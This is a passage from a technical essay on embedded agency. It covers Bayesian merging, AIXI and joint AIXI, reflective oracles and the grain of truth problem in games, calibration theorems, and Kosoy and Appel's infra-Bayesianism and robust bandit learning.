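If μ is one of her hypotheses, with prior probability w above zero, then with probability 1 this distance shrinks to zero as the history gets longer. Her probabilities approach the true ones, both for what happens tomorrow and for events that depend on the whole future, such as whether the bridge will ever go a year without a jam.

The reason is that ξ includes μ with weight w, so the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) is at least w for every history h. Under the true probabilities, this ratio does not rise on average from one day to the next, and a positive quantity that behaves this way must settle to a limit. Once it has settled, ξ and μ must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever happens next, because otherwise the ratio would keep moving.

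The theorem doesn't require the world to behave tomorrow as it did yesterday. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress this because it allows the true hypothesis to describe a world full of other learners. The agent's total error is also at most proportional to log(1/w), so she cannot keep making an error of the same size. If none of her hypotheses is true, her accumulated surprise still never exceeds that of any one hypothesis by more than a fixed amount, but convergence is no longer guaranteed.

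The theorem covers only the history the agent actually sees, so she can predict well and still act badly. Suppose she earns 0.5 a day where she is. A door that locks behind her leads to a room that pays either 1 a day or nothing, forever. Her credence that it pays 1 is 0.4, so she expects 0.4 a day from the room and never opens the door. If the room pays 1, she forgoes 0.5 a day, even though her prior included the truth and all her predictions about her actual days are correct. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe this as a general failing of Bayes-optimal agents, who maximize expected reward by their own credences. Such agents may avoid a risky action forever and so never gather the evidence that would correct their prior.

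One remedy is Thompson sampling. From time to time, the agent picks one of her hypotheses at random, with a probability equal to her credence in it, and acts for a while as though it were true. Eventually she will open the door. Such agents are asymptotically optimal in a large class of environments, meaning that the reward they can expect from now on approaches the best still available. This standard is lenient. If the room yields no reward, opening the door loses her 0.5 a day forever, but she still counts as optimal because she can no longer do better.

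### Why AIXI is missing from its own prior

AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a computer can approach from below, with estimates that never fall. Programs that may never finish have such probabilities, because we can add up the outputs seen so far but more may still come. A weighted average of these environments is another environment of the same kind. The part of AIXI that predicts is such an average, so it is among AIXI's own hypotheses.

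To choose between two actions, AIXI has to determine which has the higher expected reward, and it can't do this with certainty from estimates that may still change. According to Meulemans and colleagues, AIXI's exact choices are therefore not limit-computable. A version that only requires nearly optimal actions is limit-computable, but it is still too hard to compute to be one of its own hypotheses.

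This is not a problem as long as AIXI faces a computable environment from outside, because its prior includes that environment. But if two AIXIs play a game, each is part of the other's environment, and neither assigns the environment it faces any probability. The merging theorem then does not apply, so there is no guarantee that they would predict each other well, though they might.

The positive results on AIXI's actions do not help. MIRI mention two. AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment really is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior, but this is close to being its definition. The other result, for a modified AIXI that uses Thompson sampling, covers environments that behave like some program with access to random bits, which excludes a world that contains AIXI.

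### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI into its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts (its observations and rewards). Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the idea under the name joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only its percepts. Joint AIXI applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history of alternating actions and percepts, then chooses the actions that look best under the resulting predictions.

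Wyeth and Hutter tested the joint predictor in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. They show that for some sequences of actions, the probability the predictor gives to the next reward matching the action does not converge to 1. The probability it gives to the whole run of rewards falls toward zero as the run gets longer, whereas ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

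The difference arises because ordinary AIXI's hypotheses predict only percepts, while joint AIXI's also predict actions. No action can therefore count against ordinary AIXI's hypothesis that rewards copy actions. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis that predicts every reward correctly can still lose weight to one that better predicts the agent's actions.

No computer can generate the troublesome sequences. Joint AIXI is also harder to compute than its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about how its actions will look to its own predictor. They therefore allow these sequences and treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

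Some programs stop producing output, so the joint predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to exactly 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, in the sense that the probability it gives to the correct next percept tends to 1. This holds even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but they have not settled the question. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that mislead the unrescaled predictor, so joint AIXI may still do well in reasonable environments.

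Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) departs much further from AIXI. In its most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world, and the world can alter those bits like any others. MIRI objected that a designer outside the world judges how intelligent the agent is. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture every problem of being inside the world, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

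### The grain of truth problem

Meulemans and colleagues explain why it is hard to add the missing agent to the prior. Suppose Ann and Bob play a game, and Bob's best strategy is missing from Ann's prior. If we add it, Ann's predictions change, and so does her best strategy, which may now be missing from Bob's prior. If we add that to Bob's prior, his best strategy changes too. We need a set of strategies that already contains the best strategies of agents whose priors cover that same set.

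Matching pennies shows how hard it can be for agents to predict each other. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine the players as deterministic programs with unlimited computing power that know each other's code. If each could predict the other, no pair of choices would be stable. If the first player chose heads, the second would foresee it and choose tails, and the first would foresee that and choose tails too. If each player tries to predict the other by running its code, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever chooses.

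Game theorists avoid the regress with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half. But the equilibrium specifies what the players should believe about each other without explaining how they could learn it. The theory also needs a list of the players, although real players, as Fallenstein and colleagues remark, are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are.

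In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayes-optimal players repeat a game forever, and each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others, their play will approach a Nash equilibrium. Their result left open whether such priors exist beyond toy examples.

One toy example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player considers only a few kinds of strategy. One strategy for each number t is to cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. Another is to cooperate for as long as the other player does, and then defect for ever. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, her best strategy is one of them, so two such players have a grain of truth. They either cooperate for ever or end up defecting for ever. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best strategy is no longer in the set.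 Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment she learns about.

### How a reflective oracle works

In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop. It would not help in matching pennies if both players had one, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, not about programs that use a halting oracle. Questions about those programs require a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

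A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each query names a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The machines may flip coins and always output 0 or 1. The oracle has to satisfy a consistency condition:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
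- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way and may choose at random.

Suppose a machine is designed to refute the oracle. It queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 for certain, which would make 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 for certain, which would make 1 − q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2. The oracle therefore answers at random, and the machine outputs 1 half the time.

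The traffic forecaster could not use this solution with the drivers who all switched at one half, because they could see the exact figure she announced, and one half made them crowd onto the bridge. The machine receives only a single answer of 0 or 1, not the probability behind it.

The oracle settles matching pennies in a similar way. Fallenstein and colleagues let each player choose by making one query. It concerns a machine that outputs 1 with probability

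(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2

where a win has value 1 and a loss has value 0. The player asks whether this is greater than one half, and plays heads if the answer is 1. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. For the first player, heads is worth b and tails 1 − b, so the formula gives b. For the second player it gives 1 − a. If b were above one half, the first player would always play heads, so 1 − a would be zero and the second player would never play heads, which is a contradiction. The other unequal cases fail for similar reasons, and a and b must both be one half. Neither player has to run the other's code, so the regress never starts.

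### Why reflective oracles exist

Fallenstein and colleagues show that the oracle has consistent answers for any finite set of queries, however the machines are designed. They turn the queries into a game in which each query gets a player, who answers 0 or 1. Answering 0 gives a payoff of p, and answering 1 gives a payoff equal to the probability that the machine in the query outputs 1, given how the oracle answers the machine's own queries. To maximize the payoff, a player answers 1 when this probability is above p and 0 when it is below, and may mix the two answers when it equals p. This is the consistency condition, so any Nash equilibrium of the game gives the oracle consistent answers.

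The construction adds players who are forced to imitate the main ones, so that a machine can repeat a question or ask about itself. John Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Here, the fixed point is a set of answers that makes the machines behave as the answers describe. A more general fixed-point argument covers all queries at once but gives no method for finding the answers.

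Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm for approximating a reflective oracle. It considers the first k queries, allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs each machine for k steps, so it can check in finite time whether a set of answers has already broken the consistency condition. Then it increases k and looks for a more precise set that extends the last one. Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one sequence of extensions never breaks the condition, and a search that abandons the sequences that do will converge to a reflective oracle. This oracle is therefore limit-computable. Reflective oracles are also not halting oracles, because their random answers leave out just enough information to prevent machines from using them to decide which programs stop.

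### What agents with the oracle can learn

The oracle also handles machines that sometimes never produce an output, by assigning their missing probability to the possible outputs. Every machine then defines a complete strategy, so an agent can list all the strategies and take a weighted average of them. A machine with the oracle can compute this average. It can also compute the best response to the average, since choosing the better of two actions takes only one query, even when they are tied.

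This solves the problem that Ann and Bob could not. According to Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a machine with the oracle can compute the Bayes-optimal strategy for any prior over the environments that such machines can compute, provided that a computer can approximate the prior's weights from below. These environments include all the computable ones and those that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. An agent can therefore give positive probability to a world containing reasoners exactly like herself.

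*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves two results about what such agents learn. Leike and Taylor, who worked on the 2016 paper, also co-wrote this one. It acknowledges that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

| Setting | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
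| A known computable game that repeats for ever, in which everyone sees every move | Bayes-optimal, with independent beliefs about each opponent that give weight to every strategy computable with the oracle | With probability 1, play eventually comes as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game |
| An unknown computable game, which need not repeat | Thompson sampling, with prior weights that add up to 1 and that a computer can calculate to any precision | The probability that each agent's strategy is nearly a best response tends to 1 |

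In both cases, a computer must also be able to calculate how much the agents discount future rewards. In the unknown game, the agents need not know at first that other players exist. If they were merely Bayes-optimal there, they could fail like the agent who never opens the door.

In repeated matching pennies, Bayesian players who care very little about later rounds eventually choose heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayes-optimal player never needs to randomize. A player who has seen her opponent favour heads should exploit that bias. The players reach equilibrium because they learn from each other until nothing is left to exploit, and the oracle then breaks the ties at random.

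Earlier theorems had suggested that nothing like this was possible. John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once: the players learn to predict each other; the set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions; each player always has a nearly best response in the set; and every randomizing strategy has a deterministic counterpart that uses only actions the randomizing one is reasonably likely to take. The set of strategies computable with the oracle violates only the last condition, because it contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the t-th machine would do, which no deterministic machine can imitate.

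Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle. If we change the payoffs in matching pennies by small random amounts, two actions will almost never be exactly tied. Rational players then have no reason to randomize, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem covers only countably many games, so it does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can assign the missing probability of unfinished machines so that two actions tie. This answers the objection, but it shows how finely the oracle must adjust everyone's credences to keep them consistent.

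Self-prediction raises the same problem for a single agent. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent who is uncertain about her own strategy and learns it by watching what she does. At each step, she takes the action that looks best if she then behaves as she predicts she will. They argued that she comes to act as well as AIXI, but they had to assume that her actual strategy is one of those she considers. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this assumption can hold with a reflective oracle. Catt and colleagues' argument also needs a technical condition on how she behaves outside her usual course of action, and nobody has shown that any combination of strategies and environments satisfies it.

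### One prior over actions and percepts

Self-AIXI has one prior about itself and another about its environment, and it updates them separately. If it takes an action it did not expect, it learns something about its own strategy but nothing about the world. Meulemans and colleagues think this still places the agent outside the world. They replace both priors with a single prior over *universes*, each of which describes the agent's actions and percepts together.

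An agent with this prior conditions on what she does as well as on what she sees. Suppose she is playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself, with the payoffs from the earlier example: 0.7 each if both cooperate, 0.3 each if both defect, and 1 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. In most of the universes she takes seriously, she and the copy do the same thing. Let her credence that the copy cooperates be 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. Then she expects

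- 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.63 from cooperating
- 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 from defecting

and she cooperates. This is Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of an act, applied to an agent who predicts her own acts. Many decision theorists would object that her choice has no effect on the copy, and that defecting pays more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues know of the objection and chose the formula partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because present AI systems that predict sequences also estimate conditional probabilities. As an account of belief, the proposal does not depend on who is right. Someone who thinks she ought to defect can still agree that her own choice is evidence about what her copy will choose.

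A prior that favours short descriptions produces such links between an agent and others without a separate assumption. Describing a universe in which two agents run the same program takes fewer bits than describing one in which they run unrelated programs of the same length, so the prior gives more weight to universes whose inhabitants resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under their version of the Solomonoff prior, an agent's strategy always carries some information about her environment.

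The merging theorem also carries over. If the agent's prior gives positive probability to the true universe, her predictions of both her percepts and her own actions converge to the truth. But the true universe includes her strategy, which depends on her prior, so changing the prior changes which universe is true. A dualistic agent doesn't have this difficulty, because the environment she learns about would be the same whatever prior she had.

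The agent must also give every possible history a positive probability, so that her credences conditional on an action are always defined. This avoids the division by zero in the example of the 50 cents and the box. But merging guarantees the accuracy of these credences only for the actions she goes on to take. If she always cooperates with her copy, she may never find out whether she was right about what would happen if she defected.

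This gap helps explain why Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is best by her own beliefs, including her beliefs about how her choices correlate with those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each strategy is best given how the agents actually resemble each other. If their priors contain the truth, these agents get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

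Meulemans and colleagues show that suitable priors exist by extending the reflective oracle to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses include universes in which agents use that same predictor. Its predictions must therefore again be consistent with the behaviour they help cause. With either construction, an agent can condition on her evidence, have coherent credences about a world that contains her, and give that world a positive probability from the start.

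### One oracle for everyone

All these agents have to share an oracle, and there are many reflective oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle leads both to keep left, and another leads both to keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, each can be wrongly certain of what the other will do, and they will crash.

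Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent predicting only herself, since she can use one oracle to model both herself and her environment. Her environment does not have to use the oracle, as long as a machine with the oracle could compute it. The Reflective Universal Inductor does not obviously avoid the problem, because its guarantee concerns agents who all use the same inductor.

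The agents also keep part of the dualistic boundary. Each item in their sequence of experience is already marked as an action or a percept, and nothing in the world can damage or rewrite their strategy. Neither is true of Orseau and Ring's agent. Wyeth and Hutter note that it is unclear how an AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat the possibility of self-improvement.

The agents also have no limit on how much they can compute. MIRI point out that the agents, like AIXI, know every consequence of their beliefs. They are less demanding than AIXI in one respect, because with a suitable oracle their choices are limit-computable, while AIXI's exact choices are not. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underrated for this reason. A real computer could run the search for a reflective oracle and act at any time on the answers it has so far, but it could never tell whether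 those answers were already close to the right ones.

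## Learning when no hypothesis is true

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) still consider the grain of truth problem open, despite progress with reflective oracles. An agent with limited computing power should expect all her hypotheses to be false, at least in detail, but some Bayesian guarantees hold even then.

### What a mixture still guarantees

A Bayesian predicts with a weighted average, or mixture, of her hypotheses. As in the merging theorem, if a hypothesis h has prior weight w, the probability ξ(e) that she gives in advance to a whole sequence of evidence e satisfies

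ξ(e) ≥ w × h(e)

Her total surprise at the evidence, in bits, is log₂(1/ξ(e)). Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/ξ(e)) ≤ log₂(1/h(e)) + log₂(1/w)

If w is 1/1,024, her total surprise is at most 10 bits more than that of someone who believed h from the start. Over a million observations, that averages at most 0.00001 bits each. The derivation does not assume that h is true.

MIRI suggests thinking of the hypotheses as experts. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's credence in a hypothesis h after evidence e is w × h(e)/ξ(e), where w is her prior credence in h, and h(e) and ξ(e) are the probabilities that h and the agent assigned to e. Her credence in h therefore doubles each time h's log score gets one bit further ahead of hers. If w is 1/1,024, ten doublings bring her credence to 1, after which her predictions would match h's and she could fall no further behind.

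This guarantee is relative to the experts, so if they all predict badly, she may too. MIRI also note that, even with the guarantee, her credences in the hypotheses may swing back and forth forever, her forecasts may not be calibrated, and her estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. She may also be wrong about hidden quantities and about what causes what.

An agent can even lose a belief that was correct. Suppose the traffic forecaster has two hypotheses about a bridge, with equal credence in each:

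| Chance of a jam | Even days | Odd days |
|---|---|---|
| In fact | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| First hypothesis | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The first hypothesis loses about 0.53 bits on an average odd day, and the second loses only about 0.12 on an average even day. After 200 days, the odds in favour of the second will very probably exceed a million to one. She will then forecast 0.5 for even days, although she started with a hypothesis that was exactly right about them. Conditioning weights each hypothesis by how well it predicts all the days together, so a hypothesis's mistakes about odd days can make the agent discard what it got right about even ones. Kosoy describes this kind of failure in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

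### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

A coin lands heads once, then tails 5 times, then heads 25 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the one before. An agent thinks the flips are independent and the chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and she starts with equal credence in each. Every head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and every tail halves them, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails she has seen.

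| Flips so far | Heads minus tails | Odds in favour of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 21 | 2²¹, or about 2 million to 1 |
| 156 | −104 | 2⁻¹⁰⁴ |
| 781 | 521 | 2⁵²¹ |

She changes her mind completely at each stage, and each time she is more certain than before. Yet the bound ensures that her total surprise is never more than one bit above that of whichever hypothesis has done better, because both started with weight 1/2.

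Her predictions for individual flips are not terrible either. During the 125 tails, she thinks heads more likely for the first 21 flips and tails more likely for the last 103. But she is badly calibrated. By flip 781, she has forecast heads with a probability between 0.65 and 0.67 on 549 flips, and 532 of those, or 97%, landed heads. The next 517 flips with forecasts in that range all land tails, which brings the share of heads down to 50%. The share will keep swinging like this and never settle near two thirds.

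A Bayesian can reply that this prior ruled out such a coin, so the agent should have had a better one. If she gave equal weight to every possible bias, her forecast of heads would be (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which is Laplace's formula. This works well for any coin with a fixed bias, including a fair one, for which the more probable of the original two hypotheses would keep changing forever. But on the coin with the growing runs, her forecast would be 0.82 after 31 flips, 0.17 after 156 and 0.83 after 781. Adding the hypothesis that each flip usually repeats the last would solve that problem, but a critic could then look for a sequence on which the new prior also forecasts badly. The Solomonoff prior covers every computable pattern, but no situated agent can calculate it.

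### Calibration without a true hypothesis

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent agent must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, as long as she learns each outcome before making the next forecast. She must be equally certain of this for any selection of days she makes by a rule that uses only past data, such as the days after a jam. The agent with the coin was therefore certain she would never have the record that she in fact gets. Dawid thought this result was damaging to the theory of coherence, because forecasters check their calibration to find out whether their assumptions are wrong, and a coherent agent gives probability zero to the check revealing a problem.

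David Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic method of forecasting is calibrated on every sequence. For any such method, we can construct a sequence in which the event happens exactly when the method gives it a probability of one half or less. The forecasts then can't match how often the event happens. The traffic forecaster had a similar problem with the perverse drivers, but here nobody has to react to the forecasts, because the method is deterministic and we can work out the whole sequence before the first forecast.

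Randomizing avoids this. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in a 1998 paper that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on every sequence, to any desired precision and with probability as close to 1 as she likes. Foster later gave a simple version. Suppose she rounds her forecasts to the nearest 10%. Events to which she gave 40% have happened 6 more times than they should have, and events to which she gave 50% have happened 3 fewer times. Today she announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. If the event happens, the error grows if she announced 40% and shrinks if she announced 50%. If it doesn't happen, the reverse is true. She chooses the probabilities so that these effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not the event happens. If none of her figures has a perfect record, she can always find such a neighbouring pair, because events given 0% cannot happen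 too rarely and events given 100% cannot happen too often.

The adversary who chooses the outcomes may know the forecaster's method, all her past forecasts and the probabilities she is using today, but he must choose before he sees which figure she draws. Drivers who hear her announcement on the radio already know the figure, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Sham Kakade and Foster showed that a deterministic method can pass a weaker test, which pools forecasts that are close together. The traffic forecaster can pass this test by alternating between 0.50 and 0.51. The bridge then jams on exactly the days when she announces 0.50, so about half of the pooled days have a jam.

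That example also shows that calibration is a weak requirement. If a bridge jams every second day, a forecaster who always announces 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier penalty of 0.25 a day. A forecaster who noticed the pattern would have no penalty. Foster and Vohra's method also achieves calibration without knowledge of the subject, so a good record of calibration is weak evidence of expertise. A theory of rational belief must therefore require something besides calibration, such as low surprise compared with a rich class of rivals.

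### Hypotheses that leave things open

The forecaster lost her correct belief about even days because each of her hypotheses also had to give a probability for odd days. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to remove this requirement. They first presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, with Appel writing as Diffractor. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis that the bridge jams with chance 0.3 on even days is the set of all distributions that give a jam that chance, whatever probabilities they give for odd days. The set must be closed and convex, so it contains any average of its members. Isaac Levi called such a set a *credal set*.

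For each action, the agent calculates the expected value under every distribution in the set and takes the lowest. She then chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest.

An urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 shows how the rule works. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on red or on black and wins $1 if she is right. If it is yellow, she makes no bet and receives a payment fixed in advance. Before the draw, her plans have these worst-case expected values:

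| Payment for yellow | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 cents | 0 cents |
| $1 | 33 cents | 67 cents |

If yellow pays nothing, she should plan to bet on red, because the urn may contain no black balls. If yellow pays $1, the plan to bet on black is sure to win with the 60 balls that aren't red, while the plan to bet on red might win with only 30.

Suppose yellow pays $1, so she plans to bet on black. She then learns that the ball is not yellow. If she conditioned every distribution in her set on this news, the chance of red would lie between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Judging by the worst case, she would switch to red, although nothing unexpected had happened.

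Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this. For each distribution, the agent keeps a record of how probable it made the news, and of the reward it led her to expect if the news had been different. If there are b black balls, there are 60 − b yellow ones, so she compares

- red: 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which is 30/90 at worst
- black: b/90 + (60 − b)/90, which is always 60/90

and bets on black as planned. In the interview, Kosoy credits Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler with an equivalent rule. adamShimi, in a summary of the theory, describes its updates as ones that do not throw away useful information.

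Under this rule, her bet oddly depends on a payment for yellow that she can no longer receive, whereas many decision theorists think that only what can still happen should matter. The rule also raises a problem for a theory of belief. A Bayesian's credences after conditioning don't depend on what she wants, but the infra-Bayesian's state after updating includes rewards as well as probabilities, so we can't fully separate what she believes from what she values.

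### What Gilboa and Schmeidler give up

The urn agent violates Savage's sure-thing principle. The two rows of the table differ only in what yellow pays, and within each row yellow pays the same under both plans. The principle therefore requires her to prefer the same colour in both rows, but she switches.

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 which axioms lead to the worst-case rule. In their model, an act leads in each state to a lottery with known odds. They keep the requirements that the agent can compare any two acts, that her preferences are transitive and continuous, and that she prefers an act with a better result in every state. But they weaken the independence axiom. If she prefers one act to another, she must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same *constant* prize, but she need not when both are mixed with the same uncertain act. They also add an axiom of uncertainty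 aversion, which says that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, a $1 bet on black and a $1 bet on yellow are each worth nothing to her in the worst case. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which to take, her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when she ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken an axiom that Demski put in his middle grade, but they keep completeness and continuity, which he put in the lowest. Uncertainty aversion seems to belong in the middle grade at best, since someone who enjoys unknown odds loses nothing by it. The agent also has no more control over the states than in Savage's theory.

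The rule does protect her from a bookmaker. She will not pay anything for a $1 ticket on black, and she will not sell one for less than 67 cents. Every bet she accepts has an expected gain of at least zero under every distribution in her set. The same is true of any collection of such bets, so no collection can lose money in every possible case. The drawback is that she refuses many bets that a Bayesian with a single credence would take.

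### How much the guarantee is worth

Filan asked Kosoy what would go wrong if the agent averaged over the set. Kosoy answered that this would turn the agent back into a Bayesian. If averaging gave her a 50% chance on odd days and the true frequency was one third, her prior would again exclude the truth. If she keeps the whole set instead, it only has to contain the truth. If she can learn which of her sets contains the truth, in the long run she will get at least the worst-case reward for that set.

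Realizability is therefore a weaker assumption here, but one of her partial hypotheses must still be true. She can always ensure this by including a hypothesis that allows everything, though that hypothesis may guarantee her very little in the worst case.

The guarantee is useful in the case of the perverse drivers. Suppose the traffic forecaster has no idea how drivers will respond to her announcement. If she announces p, her Brier penalty will be p² if the bridge stays clear and (1 − p)² if it jams. Her worst-case penalty is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25 either way. This happens to be the lowest penalty anyone could get from those drivers, and she found it without a model of how they behave. Her forecast is still wrong, and 0.5 is not what she believes once she has announced it. But she now has a sensible way to choose what to announce, which conditioning did not give her.

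Kosoy and Appel's theory also needs to show that an agent can learn her partial hypotheses in a reasonable time. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the outcome only of the one she chose. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to each option. In every round, the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for it, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. If V* is the best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis, her regret after T rounds is

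R = T × V* − her expected total reward

This compares her with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.6 from the bridge and 0.4 from the tunnel. She has no regret if she averages 0.6, even if the tunnel is yielding 0.9. As Kosoy and Pathak point out, this is an easier standard than competing with the best choice in hindsight.

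Kosoy proved that for a large class of these problems, regret need grow only in proportion to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the total is about 1,000, or 0.001 a round. Her proof did not show that a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, extends the approach to problems in which each action changes the situation for the next. One kind of hypothesis they consider specifies a single recommended action for each situation and limits what can result from it, but places no limits on what can follow the other actions.

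Kosoy and Pathak then found a case that a computer can handle. In their problem, linear equations restrict which average outcomes are possible for each option, and the reward is also linear. Their simplest learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible. It picks the option with the best worst case inside the region and repeats it many times, so that the noise averages out. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Because the region starts small, the learner is at first too optimistic about each option, which leads it to try the ones that might be good. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), or about 10,000 over a million rounds. A better version has regret close to √T and runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem. No learner can do much better, because these problems include ordinary linear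 bandits, for which regret must grow at least as fast as √T.

The learner may never identify the true hypothesis. If the adversary always stays within a narrow part of what the hypothesis allows, the learner cannot tell that the rest was possible, but it can do well without knowing this. A merging theorem, by contrast, guarantees accurate credences about everything the agent will see.

The result is also narrow. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalizations of their problem are NP-hard, so computer scientists know no fast general method for solving them and doubt that one exists. The usual alternative, *agnostic* learning, assumes nothing about the world and aims to do nearly as well as the best strategy in some class. It has similar difficulties. Kosoy and Pathak note that it is often computationally intractable even where learning with a true hypothesis is easy, and that beyond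 simple prediction it can also require too much data.

### An agent who looks for herself in the world

A bandit learner is still treated as separate from her world, which takes in her choices and returns outcomes. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to remove this separation. They begin with the problem of bridge rules, which connect a description of the universe to what the agent observes. Physicists can state their laws briefly, but a rule connecting quantum fields to the pixels of a particular camera takes a very long description.

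In the interview, Kosoy gives an example of what can go wrong when someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera and all the pixels go black. The system considers the hypothesis that physics is normal unless every pixel is black, in which case a constant of nature changes. A prior that favours short descriptions gives this hypothesis significant weight because the exception is short when described in terms of pixels, even though describing it in terms of physics would be extremely complicated, since the description would have to single out one camera in the universe.

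Kosoy and Appel consider a reply based on the mixture bound. If the right bridge rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, a Solomonoff predictor should lose only about 1,000 bits in learning it. They answer that losses can grow much faster with description length when the agent has to act. Specifying a six-digit password takes about 20 bits, but guessing it may take a million attempts.

In their theory, a hypothesis jointly describes the history of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent then works out which programs are running. Roughly, a program is running if the physical history depends on its output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates this with 7 × 9. If somebody has used a working calculator to find the product, the history is compatible only with the answer 63, whereas if nothing had ever calculated it, the history would be compatible with any answer.

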